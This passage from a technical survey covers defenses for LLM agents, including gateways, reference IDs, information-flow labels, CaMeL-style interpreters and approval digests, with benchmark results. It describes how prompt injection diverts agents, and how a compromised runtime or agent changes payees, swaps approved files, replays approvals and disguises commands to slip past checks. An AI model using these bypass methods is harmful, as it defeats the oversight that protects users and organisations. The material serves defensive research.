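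Injected instructions can enter the same way. An instruction written as an ordinary sentence near the top of an email has no tag to strip, so the model reads it.

Shortened lists also create a risk that an agent will change the wrong object. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that many agents write to the record in view when a lookup hides a second match. For example, the model would not see the ninth supplier on a list of similar names if the list were cut off before it.

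### Answers with a measured capacity

*Trident* (2026) describes a system that gives the planning model no free text from untrusted sources. A separate model with no permissions reads the text and fills in a form with predefined fields. If a field allows only a fixed set of values, the planning model may see the value. It receives everything else, such as an invoice amount or a drafted reply, as a sealed reference.

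A fixed-rule monitor deducts each visible answer from a budget of bits. A choice among n values uses log₂ n bits, so asking whether an email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three suppliers sent it uses about 1.58. Failed queries and refused calls count against a second budget, because an attacker can trigger them to send signals. If the budgets are β and σ bits, and the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all randomness are held fixed, the attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions.

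That guarantee is weak at the budgets real tasks seem to need. On ReplanInject, a benchmark of tasks that mostly depend on untrusted content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone. Even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 sequences, and a single bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits. The tested budgets were too large to stop anything, so the good security results came from the sealed references, the policy and user approval.

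With four models, the system completed 54% to 74% of attacked ReplanInject runs. No attack succeeded when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and at most 4.8% succeeded when the user approved everything. Each run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent.

Hiding the text caused few failures. Of 48 failed runs the researchers read, only one failed because the planning model needed sealed text. In 27, it chose the wrong record, value or tool.

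### What AgentLeak and ASB measure

AgentDojo checks whether an attacker's action took place, so it would not detect a leak inside the system. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tests for such leaks in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario has 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs three. A leak occurs when one of the other fields appears in any of seven channels, including the final answer, messages between agents and shared memory.

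In multi-agent systems without defenses, messages between agents leaked protected data in 68.8% of runs, and final answers did in 27.2%. The standard is strict, since data in a message between two agents in the same company counts as a leak even if no outsider reads it. A language model judge found 82% of the detected leaks, mostly paraphrases. On a test set, the judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages.

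*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can get an agent to use a particular tool. It covers ten settings, including finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools. In its direct attacks, the attacker adds text to the user's prompt and a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit, and succeeds if the agent uses that tool. ASB also includes attacks through tool results, poisoned memory and hidden instructions in the system prompt, but Ma and Schmid ran only the five styles of direct attack, with 400 cases each.

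### SecureClaw's results

The main comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. It covered 629 attacked and 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, 496 attacked AgentLeak scenarios and 2,000 ASB cases. Two of the other defenses, IPIGuard and DRIFT, constrain the agent's planning from inside the runtime. Faramesh checks actions before they run but leaves the data with the model.

| System | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | AgentLeak scenarios with a leak | ASB attacks that succeeded | ASB tasks completed under attack |
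|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.5% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 0.9% |
| IPIGuard | 15.3% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 99.6% | 22.1% |
| DRIFT | 2.4% | 59.8% | 72.2% | 87.8% | 0.5% |
| Faramesh | 22.9% | 60.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% |

SecureClaw failed on 4 of 629 attacks in AgentDojo, 16 of 496 scenarios in AgentLeak and none of the 2,000 attacks in ASB. Fifteen of the AgentLeak failures were in final answers and one was in a message between agents. The agents completed 74.6% of the attacked AgentLeak tasks, so they didn't avoid leaks simply by refusing to work.

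The AgentLeak result is the most informative because no other defense in the table came close. The zero on ASB is less impressive because attacks there need a tool that the attacker has added, so any enforcement component that refuses unknown tools should stop them. Faramesh did equally well on ASB. Direct attacks also arrive in the user's prompt, so they hardly test whether a defense protects data that the agent reads.

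Ma and Schmid attribute SecureClaw's high task completion on ASB to recovery after refusals, but recovery can't explain most of SecureClaw's lead over Faramesh. In a sample of 50 ASB tasks, SecureClaw completed 70% without recovery, already far above Faramesh's 3.7%, and 86% with it. Recovery let no attacks through in that sample, and in 30 AgentLeak tasks it raised completion from 40% to 67%.

Ma and Schmid also ran all 2,000 ASB cases on four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, and no attack succeeded against SecureClaw. Against undefended agents, 64.6% of attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% on Qwen3.7-Plus. The AgentLeak test on another model covered only 50 cases, and SecureClaw has no AgentDojo results on newer models. Such results might not reveal much, because an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 AgentDojo attacks in *Trident*'s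 tests.

On the same AgentDojo tasks, an adapted version of Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, as many as SecureClaw, and let through 24 attacks. CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading any untrusted data, stopped every attack but completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks.

### Removing one protection at a time

To find out which part of SecureClaw stops which failure, Ma and Schmid switched off the references, the execution boundary or both. They measured leaks in 24 attacked AgentLeak scenarios:

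| Configuration | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both protections | 0 | 0 |
| References only | 0 | 0 |
| Execution boundary only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 6 | 1 |

As expected from the design, the execution boundary made little difference to leaks, because refusing an email doesn't remove a secret the model has already read. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the full benchmark, where Faramesh leaked as often as an undefended agent.

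References don't stop unauthorized actions. In a separate payment test, the runtime raised an approved $100 payment to $10,000, redirected a payment, forged an approval and replayed an old one. All four payments went through without the execution boundary, and none did with it.

A larger set of 29 tests simulated a compromised runtime. Twenty-five were attacks, such as changing the recipient after approval, using an approval from another session or sending an expired approval. The executor refused all 25 and accepted the four legitimate requests. Some of the tests apply only to an optional version of SecureClaw that splits the policy engine between two servers. All 29 cover the path from approval to action, and none involves a guessed or expired reference ID. The results are good evidence that the known checks work as written, but they can't rule out an attack that the designers didn't think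 of.

### The four attacks that still succeed

In three of the four successful AgentDojo attacks, the principal was wrong or context was missing. The policy allowed that kind of action, but the attacker had chosen whom it was directed to. In the fourth, the agent applied a permitted workspace action to the wrong object.

These attacks pass every check because the request is already wrong when the model proposes it. Suppose the model reads an attacker's sentence and proposes emailing INV_42 to the attacker's address. The gateway copies that address into the request, and a policy that allows the agent to send invoices approves it. At commit, the caller and session are correct, the approval is new, and the digest matches because nothing has changed since the preview. Ma and Schmid's theorem about the executor covers only whether it carries out the approved request, so it holds here too.

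The ID's record could stop the email, but only if its permitted destinations were configured to exclude the attacker's address. Ma and Schmid recommend policies that specify the principal and the object more precisely, which is what the object permissions in AC4A and Zanzibar do.

Two later runs with effectively the same settings had one and two successful attacks, so the figure of four is not a precise failure rate.

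### Lost tasks and missed fields

Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 68 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's score also depends on trusted code that turns aliases back into real values for tools and scoring. In a separate run without this translation, completion under attack fell from 331 to 282 of 629 tasks. A deployed system would need the same translation, or a user could receive an answer containing `EMAIL_REF_3` instead of an address. A policy check takes about 15 milliseconds, a minor delay by comparison.

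The more serious weakness is that the gateway protects only the fields it recognizes. Ma and Schmid made it miss fields at random and counted the attacked AgentLeak scenarios in which an exact protected value leaked:

| Share of protected fields missed | Scenarios with a leak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 496 (3.6%) |
| 5% | 44 of 496 (8.9%) |
| 10% | 65 of 496 (13.1%) |
| 20% | 85 of 496 (17.1%) |

At a 1% miss rate, the share of scenarios with a leak is more than three times the share of missed fields, because each scenario has many fields and a single miss can cause a leak. The same thing happened with an automatic detector that found 99.2% of protected fields. The 351 fields it missed were spread over 117 of the 996 tasks.

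Marking too many fields as protected does far less harm than marking too few. When the gateway wrongly protected up to 20% of the harmless fields, no protected value leaked and the agents completed about 82% of tasks. A cautious rule that chose fields from the database schema, the formal description of each record, also prevented every such leak, and agents completed 85.9% of tasks. Builders should therefore protect a field whenever they are in doubt.

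A schema helps only with data that has one. Xia and Park describe a debugging command that listed running programs, including one with an API key in the middle of its command line. That output had no field called "key" for a gateway to protect, and a scanner looking for the usual `api_key=` pattern would have missed the key.

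## Labelling values and tracking where they go

When data arrives, SecureClaw's gateway controls what the model may see. After that, nothing records that a sentence in the agent's draft came from the invoice, or that an account number came from a stranger's email. A label keeps this record as metadata on a value, showing where the value came from or who may read it. Software passes the label on whenever it copies the value or combines it with another. Security researchers call this information-flow control, and its theory dates from the 1970s.

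### Labels and the join

An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label specifies who may read it, either as "public" or "secret" or as a list of readers. *SPA* (2026) traces the two kinds to classic security models. The Bell–LaPadula model forbids secret data from reaching anyone without permission to read it, and the Biba model forbids untrusted data from influencing an action that needs trusted input.

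Labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. For example, trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. When software combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Combining a trusted value with an untrusted one therefore gives an untrusted result.

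For lists of readers, the join is the intersection. Suppose A and B may read one document, and B and C may read another. A summary of both then has this label:

{A, B} ⊔ {B, C} = {A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

Only B may read everything that went into the summary. If A asked for the summary, a system that checks its answers would have to withhold it.

Joins never remove a restriction, so removing one requires a deliberate step. For secret data, this step is called declassification, as in SecureClaw's planning summaries. For untrusted data, it is called endorsement and means accepting the data as trusted.

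### How one email affects everything after it

The join is easy to apply when a program adds two numbers, but *GIF* (2026) points out that the classical rules don't cover a language model, which mixes all its inputs in one computation. The cautious solution is to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. Once the clerk's agent has read one email from a stranger, every call it proposes is labelled untrusted, including the correct payment.

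This spread is known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) models tasks and groups of agents as graphs to measure how much work label creep prevents. Giving sensitive tools to only some of the agents reduced this loss, but even an ideal structure could not reliably prevent it, so the paper argues that systems also need ways to declassify data.

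Another option is to pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), one such system gave the same result as full tracking in more than 85% of cases. This option loses the guarantee that full tracking provides, and an attacker would look for cases where the system misses an influence.

### Hiding values from the planner

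Microsoft's FIDES avoids most of the spread by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Microsoft released it as part of its Agent Framework in May 2026 (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

With the clerk's request to pay invoice 42, FIDES would work like this:

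1. The request enters the conversation history with the label "trusted, public". The history as a whole also has a label, which starts out the same.
2. The model proposes a call to `read_emails`. The tool returns the emails with a label on each field.
3. A function called HIDE goes through the result. It leaves a field visible if the field's label is no more restrictive than the history's. Otherwise it stores the value and its label in memory and puts only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`, into the history.
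4. The model plans its next call from this history and can use variable names as arguments.
5. A function called EXPAND replaces each name with the stored value and its label. The proposed call now has one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument.
6. Fixed code compares these labels with the tool's policy and either runs the call or refuses it. The result of a call gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

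The history stays trusted because the model receives the name `#read_emails_0.body` instead of the email's text, and that name is the same whether the email contains a greeting or an attack. A variable resembles the reference IDs that SecureClaw holds outside the runtime, but FIDES keeps its variables in the planner's memory. Its guarantee therefore depends on the loop software, and an attacker who controlled the whole runtime could bypass the check.

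### Extracting an answer with a fixed form

When a task requires a model to read the hidden text, FIDES uses a second, quarantined model with no tools, much like the one in *Trident*. The planner sends this model a question and some variables, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable labelled with the join of the labels involved. For example, to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner can pass the answer to the messaging tool without reading it.

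This isn't enough when the next step depends on the content. Suppose the clerk says, "Pay invoice 42 unless the supplier's latest email withdraws it." To find out whether the email does so, the planner can query the quarantined model for an answer that fits a schema, in this case a Boolean. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing tokens that break the required form, ensures that the answer is "true" or "false".

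FIDES can include the answer's type in its label. Types have an order too, based on how much information they can carry:

Boolean ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then allow a payment that depends on an untrusted Boolean but refuse one that depends on untrusted free text, because a Boolean carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. As in *Trident*, that bit can still do harm, here by deciding whether the supplier gets paid.

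Costa and colleagues describe an agent that checks emails for a meeting request. It learns from a Boolean that there is one, then has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar in a variable. An attacker can't make the agent call a different tool, but can still choose the time and the guests. In a payment, the equivalent would be choosing the account number.

### Checking the invoice payment

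Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. The second allows a tool to send data only if every recipient may read it. A messaging tool can require each call to satisfy both policies or at least one. If one is enough, the clerk can deliberately send a document to a new reader from a trusted context, but an injected instruction can't cause the document to be sent to that reader.

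Suppose the accounting system's records are trusted, emails are untrusted, and only the clerk and the manager may read the invoice. Payments use the first policy, and emails need to satisfy only one of the two:

| Proposed call | Labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the account in the supplier's record | Decision and arguments trusted | Allow |
| Pay the account in an email variable | Decision trusted, account untrusted | Refuse |
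| Pay the supplier's account after the model has read the email itself | Decision untrusted | Refuse |
| Send the invoice to the manager after reading the email | Decision untrusted, manager a permitted reader | Allow |
| Send the invoice to an outsider after reading the email | Decision untrusted, outsider not a permitted reader | Refuse |
| Pay invoice 24 by mistake, using its accounting record | Decision and arguments trusted | Allow |

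The third call would have been correct, but the policy cannot determine that. The last call passes because labels record only sources and readers, so they can't distinguish one trusted invoice from another. Telling invoices apart still requires permissions over objects.

### What FIDES stopped on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy check switched off and none with the check on. A basic agent with labels and policies also stopped every attack, so the benefit of hiding values shows up in the share of tasks completed without an attack:

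| Suite | Basic agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with policies. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better. Travel tasks were the exception with GPT-4o. Many of the travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding values only made the tasks harder.

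In 43.8% of banking tasks, the agent's next step depends on the data, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy refuses the transaction. The agent can't complete such a task on its own unless someone endorses the file or the policy accepts a narrow answer from it.

Hiding text can also lead to bad decisions. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates but not the hidden subject lines, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the password change broke no policy.

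The result of zero successful attacks depends on favorable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a trusted field. Their test policies also didn't check tool arguments, so the agent could send money to an account number from an email if it had decided to pay before reading the email. They left constrained decoding out of the tested planner, so the results don't show how well narrow types justify releasing data.

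### Where the first labels come from

Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide which data is trusted and who may read it. For email, Costa and colleagues suggest treating the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, and trusting the sender's address when the mail server can authenticate it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which people can register readers by hand or software can infer them from contacts and existing access control lists. Labels inferred from those lists carry over any mistakes in them. If someone accidentally shared a payroll folder with the whole company, every file in it would get a label that lets the whole company read it.

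Some tools will have no labels. Treating their output as untrusted is safe, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that the agent may then block legitimate work without anyone noticing. *APPA* (2026) instead keeps a partial label that lists the sources nobody has classified yet. Its rules ensure that a call allowed under the partial label would still be allowed once the missing labels are filled in.

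Propagation rules cannot correct a wrong initial label, so if a fraudster changed bank details in the accounting system, those details would still count as trusted.

### Asking the user less often

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparing agents by completion rate alone is unfair to designs like FIDES. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask users to approve consequential actions, but an undefended agent is scored as if the user approved every action, and FIDES as if the user approved none.

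Two proposed measures count approvals. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of calls that need a person's approval across successfully completed tasks. TCR@k is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each, so TCR@0 counts only the tasks it completes without any.

The Prudentia agent keeps FIDES's enforcement but changes the planning. It gives the model the policies that apply and the label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The model can also ask the user to endorse the contents. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

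On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% against 75.7%.

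The second benchmark, WASP, tests a browser agent on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Depending on the site and model, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. WASP was an easy case for Prudentia because the only ordinary tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires reading untrusted text.

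The approval counts come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop a harmful call. Endorsement makes that assumption riskier because if an attacker has added an eleventh task to the email and the user overlooks it, the agent treats all eleven as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues omit a similar option for declassifying data because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

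### CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract data from untrusted text.

The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs that tool's policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

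If the clerk's agent planned to extract an account number from an email and pay that account, an attacker could change the number but couldn't add a step to the program. The payment policy would then block the call because the number came from the email. Kolluri and colleagues note that the planner can't revise its plan after seeing a tool's result, whereas FIDES can open a variable, subject to the restrictions that follow.

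CaMeL's usefulness varies greatly with the model that writes the programs. In published AgentDojo results, it completed 74.3% of travel tasks with o4-mini-high but 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. One attack out of 963 succeeded with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each tool also needs a policy function. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) warn that a company with hundreds of APIs could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend a shared rule language that people can audit centrally.

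### Leaks through the choice of action

An observer can learn things that tracking tags on values doesn't reveal. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number. No request contains the secret, but anyone who counts the requests learns it. A program that fails only when a secret meets some condition also reveals one bit each time it runs.

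These are implicit flows, and FIDES has the same gap. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which roughly means that for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the secrets does not change what the agent writes to public places. It doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of actions. If the clerk's agent postpones a payment whenever the company's balance is too low, the supplier learns something about the balance without receiving any data from the account.

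A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because, in practice, an agent that had read a secret could no longer use any tool that writes to a public place. Tallam and Miller suggest a compromise in which the interpreter caps loops whose length depends on a secret and asks for confirmation before any lasting action inside them.

### Checking a plan before it runs

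CaMeL's policies look at one call at a time, when the program reaches it. If a payment needs a manager's approval that the plan never requests, the agent may do all the preparatory work before the last call fails. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the whole program first:

1. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps and the possible moves between them. Conditions become branches, and a loop can either repeat or end.
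2. It marks where each variable comes from. A value derived from several others gets the least trusted origin among them.
3. It passes the map to nuXmv, a model checker that tests whether a rule holds on every path.
4. If a path breaks a rule, nuXmv returns it as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

The rules use temporal logic. AG means "at every step on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". For invoice payments, two rules could be:

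AG(send_payment ⇒ approval_requested)

AG(invoice_opened ⇒ AF(invoice_paid ∨ invoice_returned))

The first requires an approval request before any payment. The second stops the agent from leaving an invoice half-processed, which no check on a single call could detect.

CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. Most of the rest depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. On 97 tasks without attacks, 22 plans failed under both systems because they didn't do what the user wanted. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75. Nine passed only under CaMeLoT and seven only under CaMeL, so CaMeLoT's check before the run can't replace CaMeL's check at each call.

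Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result doesn't show how often real plans break such rules.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A model selects from a fixed set of rule forms, and trusted code writes the formulas. This method identified exactly the required state-changing tools in 85 of the 97 tasks.

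The advance check treats anything it can't classify as untrusted. For example, the author of a calendar entry may be unknown until the program reads it. CaMeLoT will therefore reject some safe plans, though each wrong rejection usually requires only one more attempt at writing the plan.

### Capabilities that a compiler can track

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which an agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program. As with Hardy's capabilities, a program can use a file or the network only if it holds a value that grants access. An experimental feature of Scala 3 also records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses.

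The following program, adapted from their example, tries to do two things with a confidential invoice. Here `out` is a capability for writing to a file:

```scala
val invoice: Classified[String] = readClassified("invoice42.txt")

invoice.map(text => text.length)                 // accepted
invoice.map(text => { out.write(text); text })   // rejected
```

`Classified` is a sealed container. Its `map` method applies a function to the contents and seals the result, but accepts only functions that use no capabilities, such as one that counts characters. The function on the last line uses `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} String`, and the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. The agent also can't read the contents by printing them, because it sees `Classified(****)` where the user sees the text. A trusted local model can summarize the invoice, and the summary stays sealed.

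Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets, using planted instructions and direct requests to reveal the secrets. With the sealed container, no secret appeared in the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, where the benchmark counted one successful attack in 1,926 trials. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's. They describe the completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT did worse in all four suites. In the workspace suite, it completed 52.9% of tasks, compared with CaMeL's 81.4%.

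*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up system, lets a model write code at marked points inside a running program. The code can use only the variables and tools available at that point, so a developer limits the agent's permissions by limiting what is in scope. If any line fails the compiler's checks, none of the code runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer service tasks, against 90.0% for an agent that called the same tools directly. A gap of 14 points would matter to most companies, though Zhao and colleagues call the result "on par".

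The compiler's guarantee is stronger for secrecy than for integrity. Odersky and colleagues accept that injected text can still influence the agent, and they prevent only actions that its capabilities don't cover. The compiler also doesn't check programs that the agent starts outside Scala, and an agent could leak a bit of information by varying how long a computation takes. Like SecureClaw's gateway, TACIT protects only the data it recognizes, which is files in folders listed as protected.

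## Tying an approval to the exact request that runs

Permissions, references and labels all lead to a decision about a request, but the request runs later. The delay may be a few milliseconds when a policy engine decides, but it can be days when a person does. A manager might approve payment of invoice 42 on Friday, and the agent might not send it until Monday. By then, the agent runtime could have changed the payee, the supplier could have replaced the invoice, or the clerk could have lost the right to pay it.

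### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe how this can happen in agents when one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it. They took 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 were open to this failure, though they were counting opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks.

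Shortening the gap between check and use helps only up to a point. When Lilienthal and Hong fused risky pairs of calls into single operations, the average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, which is still long enough for an attacker's program to act. Fusing the two steps is also impossible when a manager has to approve the payment between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on the problem. The second found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

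The other approach is to accept the delay but make the approval valid only for the exact request that was approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that European rules already require this for remote payments. The customer's authentication code must depend on the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code.

### Approving and paying invoice 42

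For the clerk's agent, the procedure could look like this:

1. Trusted code writes the request in canonical form, which means in one fixed way. It takes the clerk's identity from the login and the invoice's version from the accounting system, so neither comes from the model.

```json
{"amount_cents":420000,"currency":"USD","invoice":"42","operation":"pay","payee":"account-7731","principal":"clerk-17","version":3}
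```

2. The same code computes a request digest from this text.
3. The manager approves the request, and the approval service issues a grant. The grant contains the request digest, the facts that justified the approval (version 3 is current, and the clerk may pay it) and a nonce, the single-use number. A keyed digest covers all three. The runtime can compute an ordinary digest for any request, but it can't produce a valid grant without the secret key.
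4. The sink, which here is the executor that calls the bank, checks the keyed digest. It then writes the request it is about to run in canonical form, recomputes the request digest and compares it with the one in the grant. It also reads the facts again from their sources.
5. If everything matches, the sink spends the nonce and makes the payment, as a single step where the bank's interface allows it.

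Different changes fail at different checks:

| What happens after the manager approves | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The runtime changes the payee | Request digest |
| The runtime changes the version from 3 to 4 | Request digest |
| The supplier issues version 4, and the request still contains version 3 | Current facts |
| The runtime edits the grant to fit a new payee | Keyed digest |
| The runtime sends the paid request again | Nonce |

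In the third row, the request is exactly what the manager approved, so its digest matches. Only checking the accounting system again shows that the invoice is out of date. If the builder had left the version out of both the request and the facts, the payment would have gone through in the second and third rows.

The sink can also run a stored copy of the approved request instead of whatever the runtime sends after the approval. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that works this way. If the agent resends its arguments and they don't match the approved digest, the gateway rejects the request.

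Many products don't bind an approval to the exact request that runs. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for building agents and could measure the binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three bound the approval to the arguments, and a fourth did so unless someone could write to its session database. In the other four, after the approval was given, someone could still change what would run. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the agent resumed. These results apply to the default mechanisms, and a careful developer could close some of the gaps.

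### An approved intent and a swapped file

An approval can also fail to cover the content that runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which a planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or refuses them, an executor runs them and an auditor reviews the records. In the first version, the gate approved an intent, a structured description of the action, but the content to run was in a separate file that the agent had prepared. The agent could get the intent approved, then replace the file before the executor ran it.

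In tests, two of seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file. Jing then changed the gate to record a digest of the file's bytes, which both the gate and the executor now recompute before the file runs. After the fix, none of the seven variants ran. In the larger benchmark, which included 31 attacks that altered or misused an approval, adding the byte check to the executor raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

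At one stage, approvals could also be reused, and the system blocked only 77.8% of replays. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%. The executor itself records that an approval has been used, because a separate bookkeeping step could fail and leave the approval valid. Jing found the flaw by running a used approval again. The summary scores had not revealed it because each replay looked like an ordinary approved action.

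The byte check did not help against another group of attacks, in which the agent disguised a dangerous command before seeking approval. The check only ensures that the approved command is the one that runs, even if the gate misread it. The system allowed 30.8% of 117 such commands with or without the check. Some wrote a protected path in an unusual way, and others reached the file through Python instead of the shell. Jing estimates that an operating-system sandbox cuts the share to 7.7%.

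### One request, many spellings

A canonical form has to produce the same text for requests that mean the same thing and different text for requests that don't. If one payment can produce two digests, the sink may refuse a valid request. If two different payments produce the same digest, an approval for one also covers the other.

When a valid approval fails, the cause is usually an encoding error. RFC 8785, a standard for canonical JSON, fixes field order and number format, but Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimals as Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that a verifier written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample decimals. It would then reject a valid approval, though an attacker would gain nothing. Writing the amount as a whole number of cents avoids the problem.

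Joining a request's fields without marking where each one ends is dangerous because two different requests can produce the same string, and an approval for one could then be used for the other. For example, account 12 with amount 345 and account 123 with amount 45 both become "12345". JSON prevents this by naming and separating its fields.

Default values are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the request. If the clerk's request doesn't specify a currency and the bank later changes its default from dollars to euros, the digest still matches, but the payment is different. Trusted code can fill in every default before computing the digest. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for attesting to requests sent to language model services, instead adds a list of the selected fields that were absent, so the digest also covers their absence.

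If the canonical form drops a field that the payment service uses, the agent can change that field after approval. Kodathala and colleagues give each tool a closed schema (a fixed list of permitted arguments) and refuse any call with an unknown argument. They also limit each call to one amount and one currency, so an agent can't add a second amount to disrupt a check on the total.

Aliases are harder because what they refer to can change while their text stays the same. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) reports this flaw in an early version of ZTAC, a system designed to prevent such errors. A reviewer approved a request to read a file that was actually a link to a harmless test certificate. A script then redirected the link to a file of credentials, and the approval still matched because the link's name was the same. ZTAC now binds each approval to the file that the name refers to.

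Commey found a similar flaw in approvals for saving code changes. After a reviewer approved a small correction, the agent could add another file to the same change. ZTAC now also binds these approvals to the state of the code repository. When Commey removed both bindings but still checked the exact request, two more of the 74 test attacks succeeded. The equivalent mistake in the invoice case would be to approve payment to "the supplier's usual account" and look up the number later.

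### Faramesh's canonical actions

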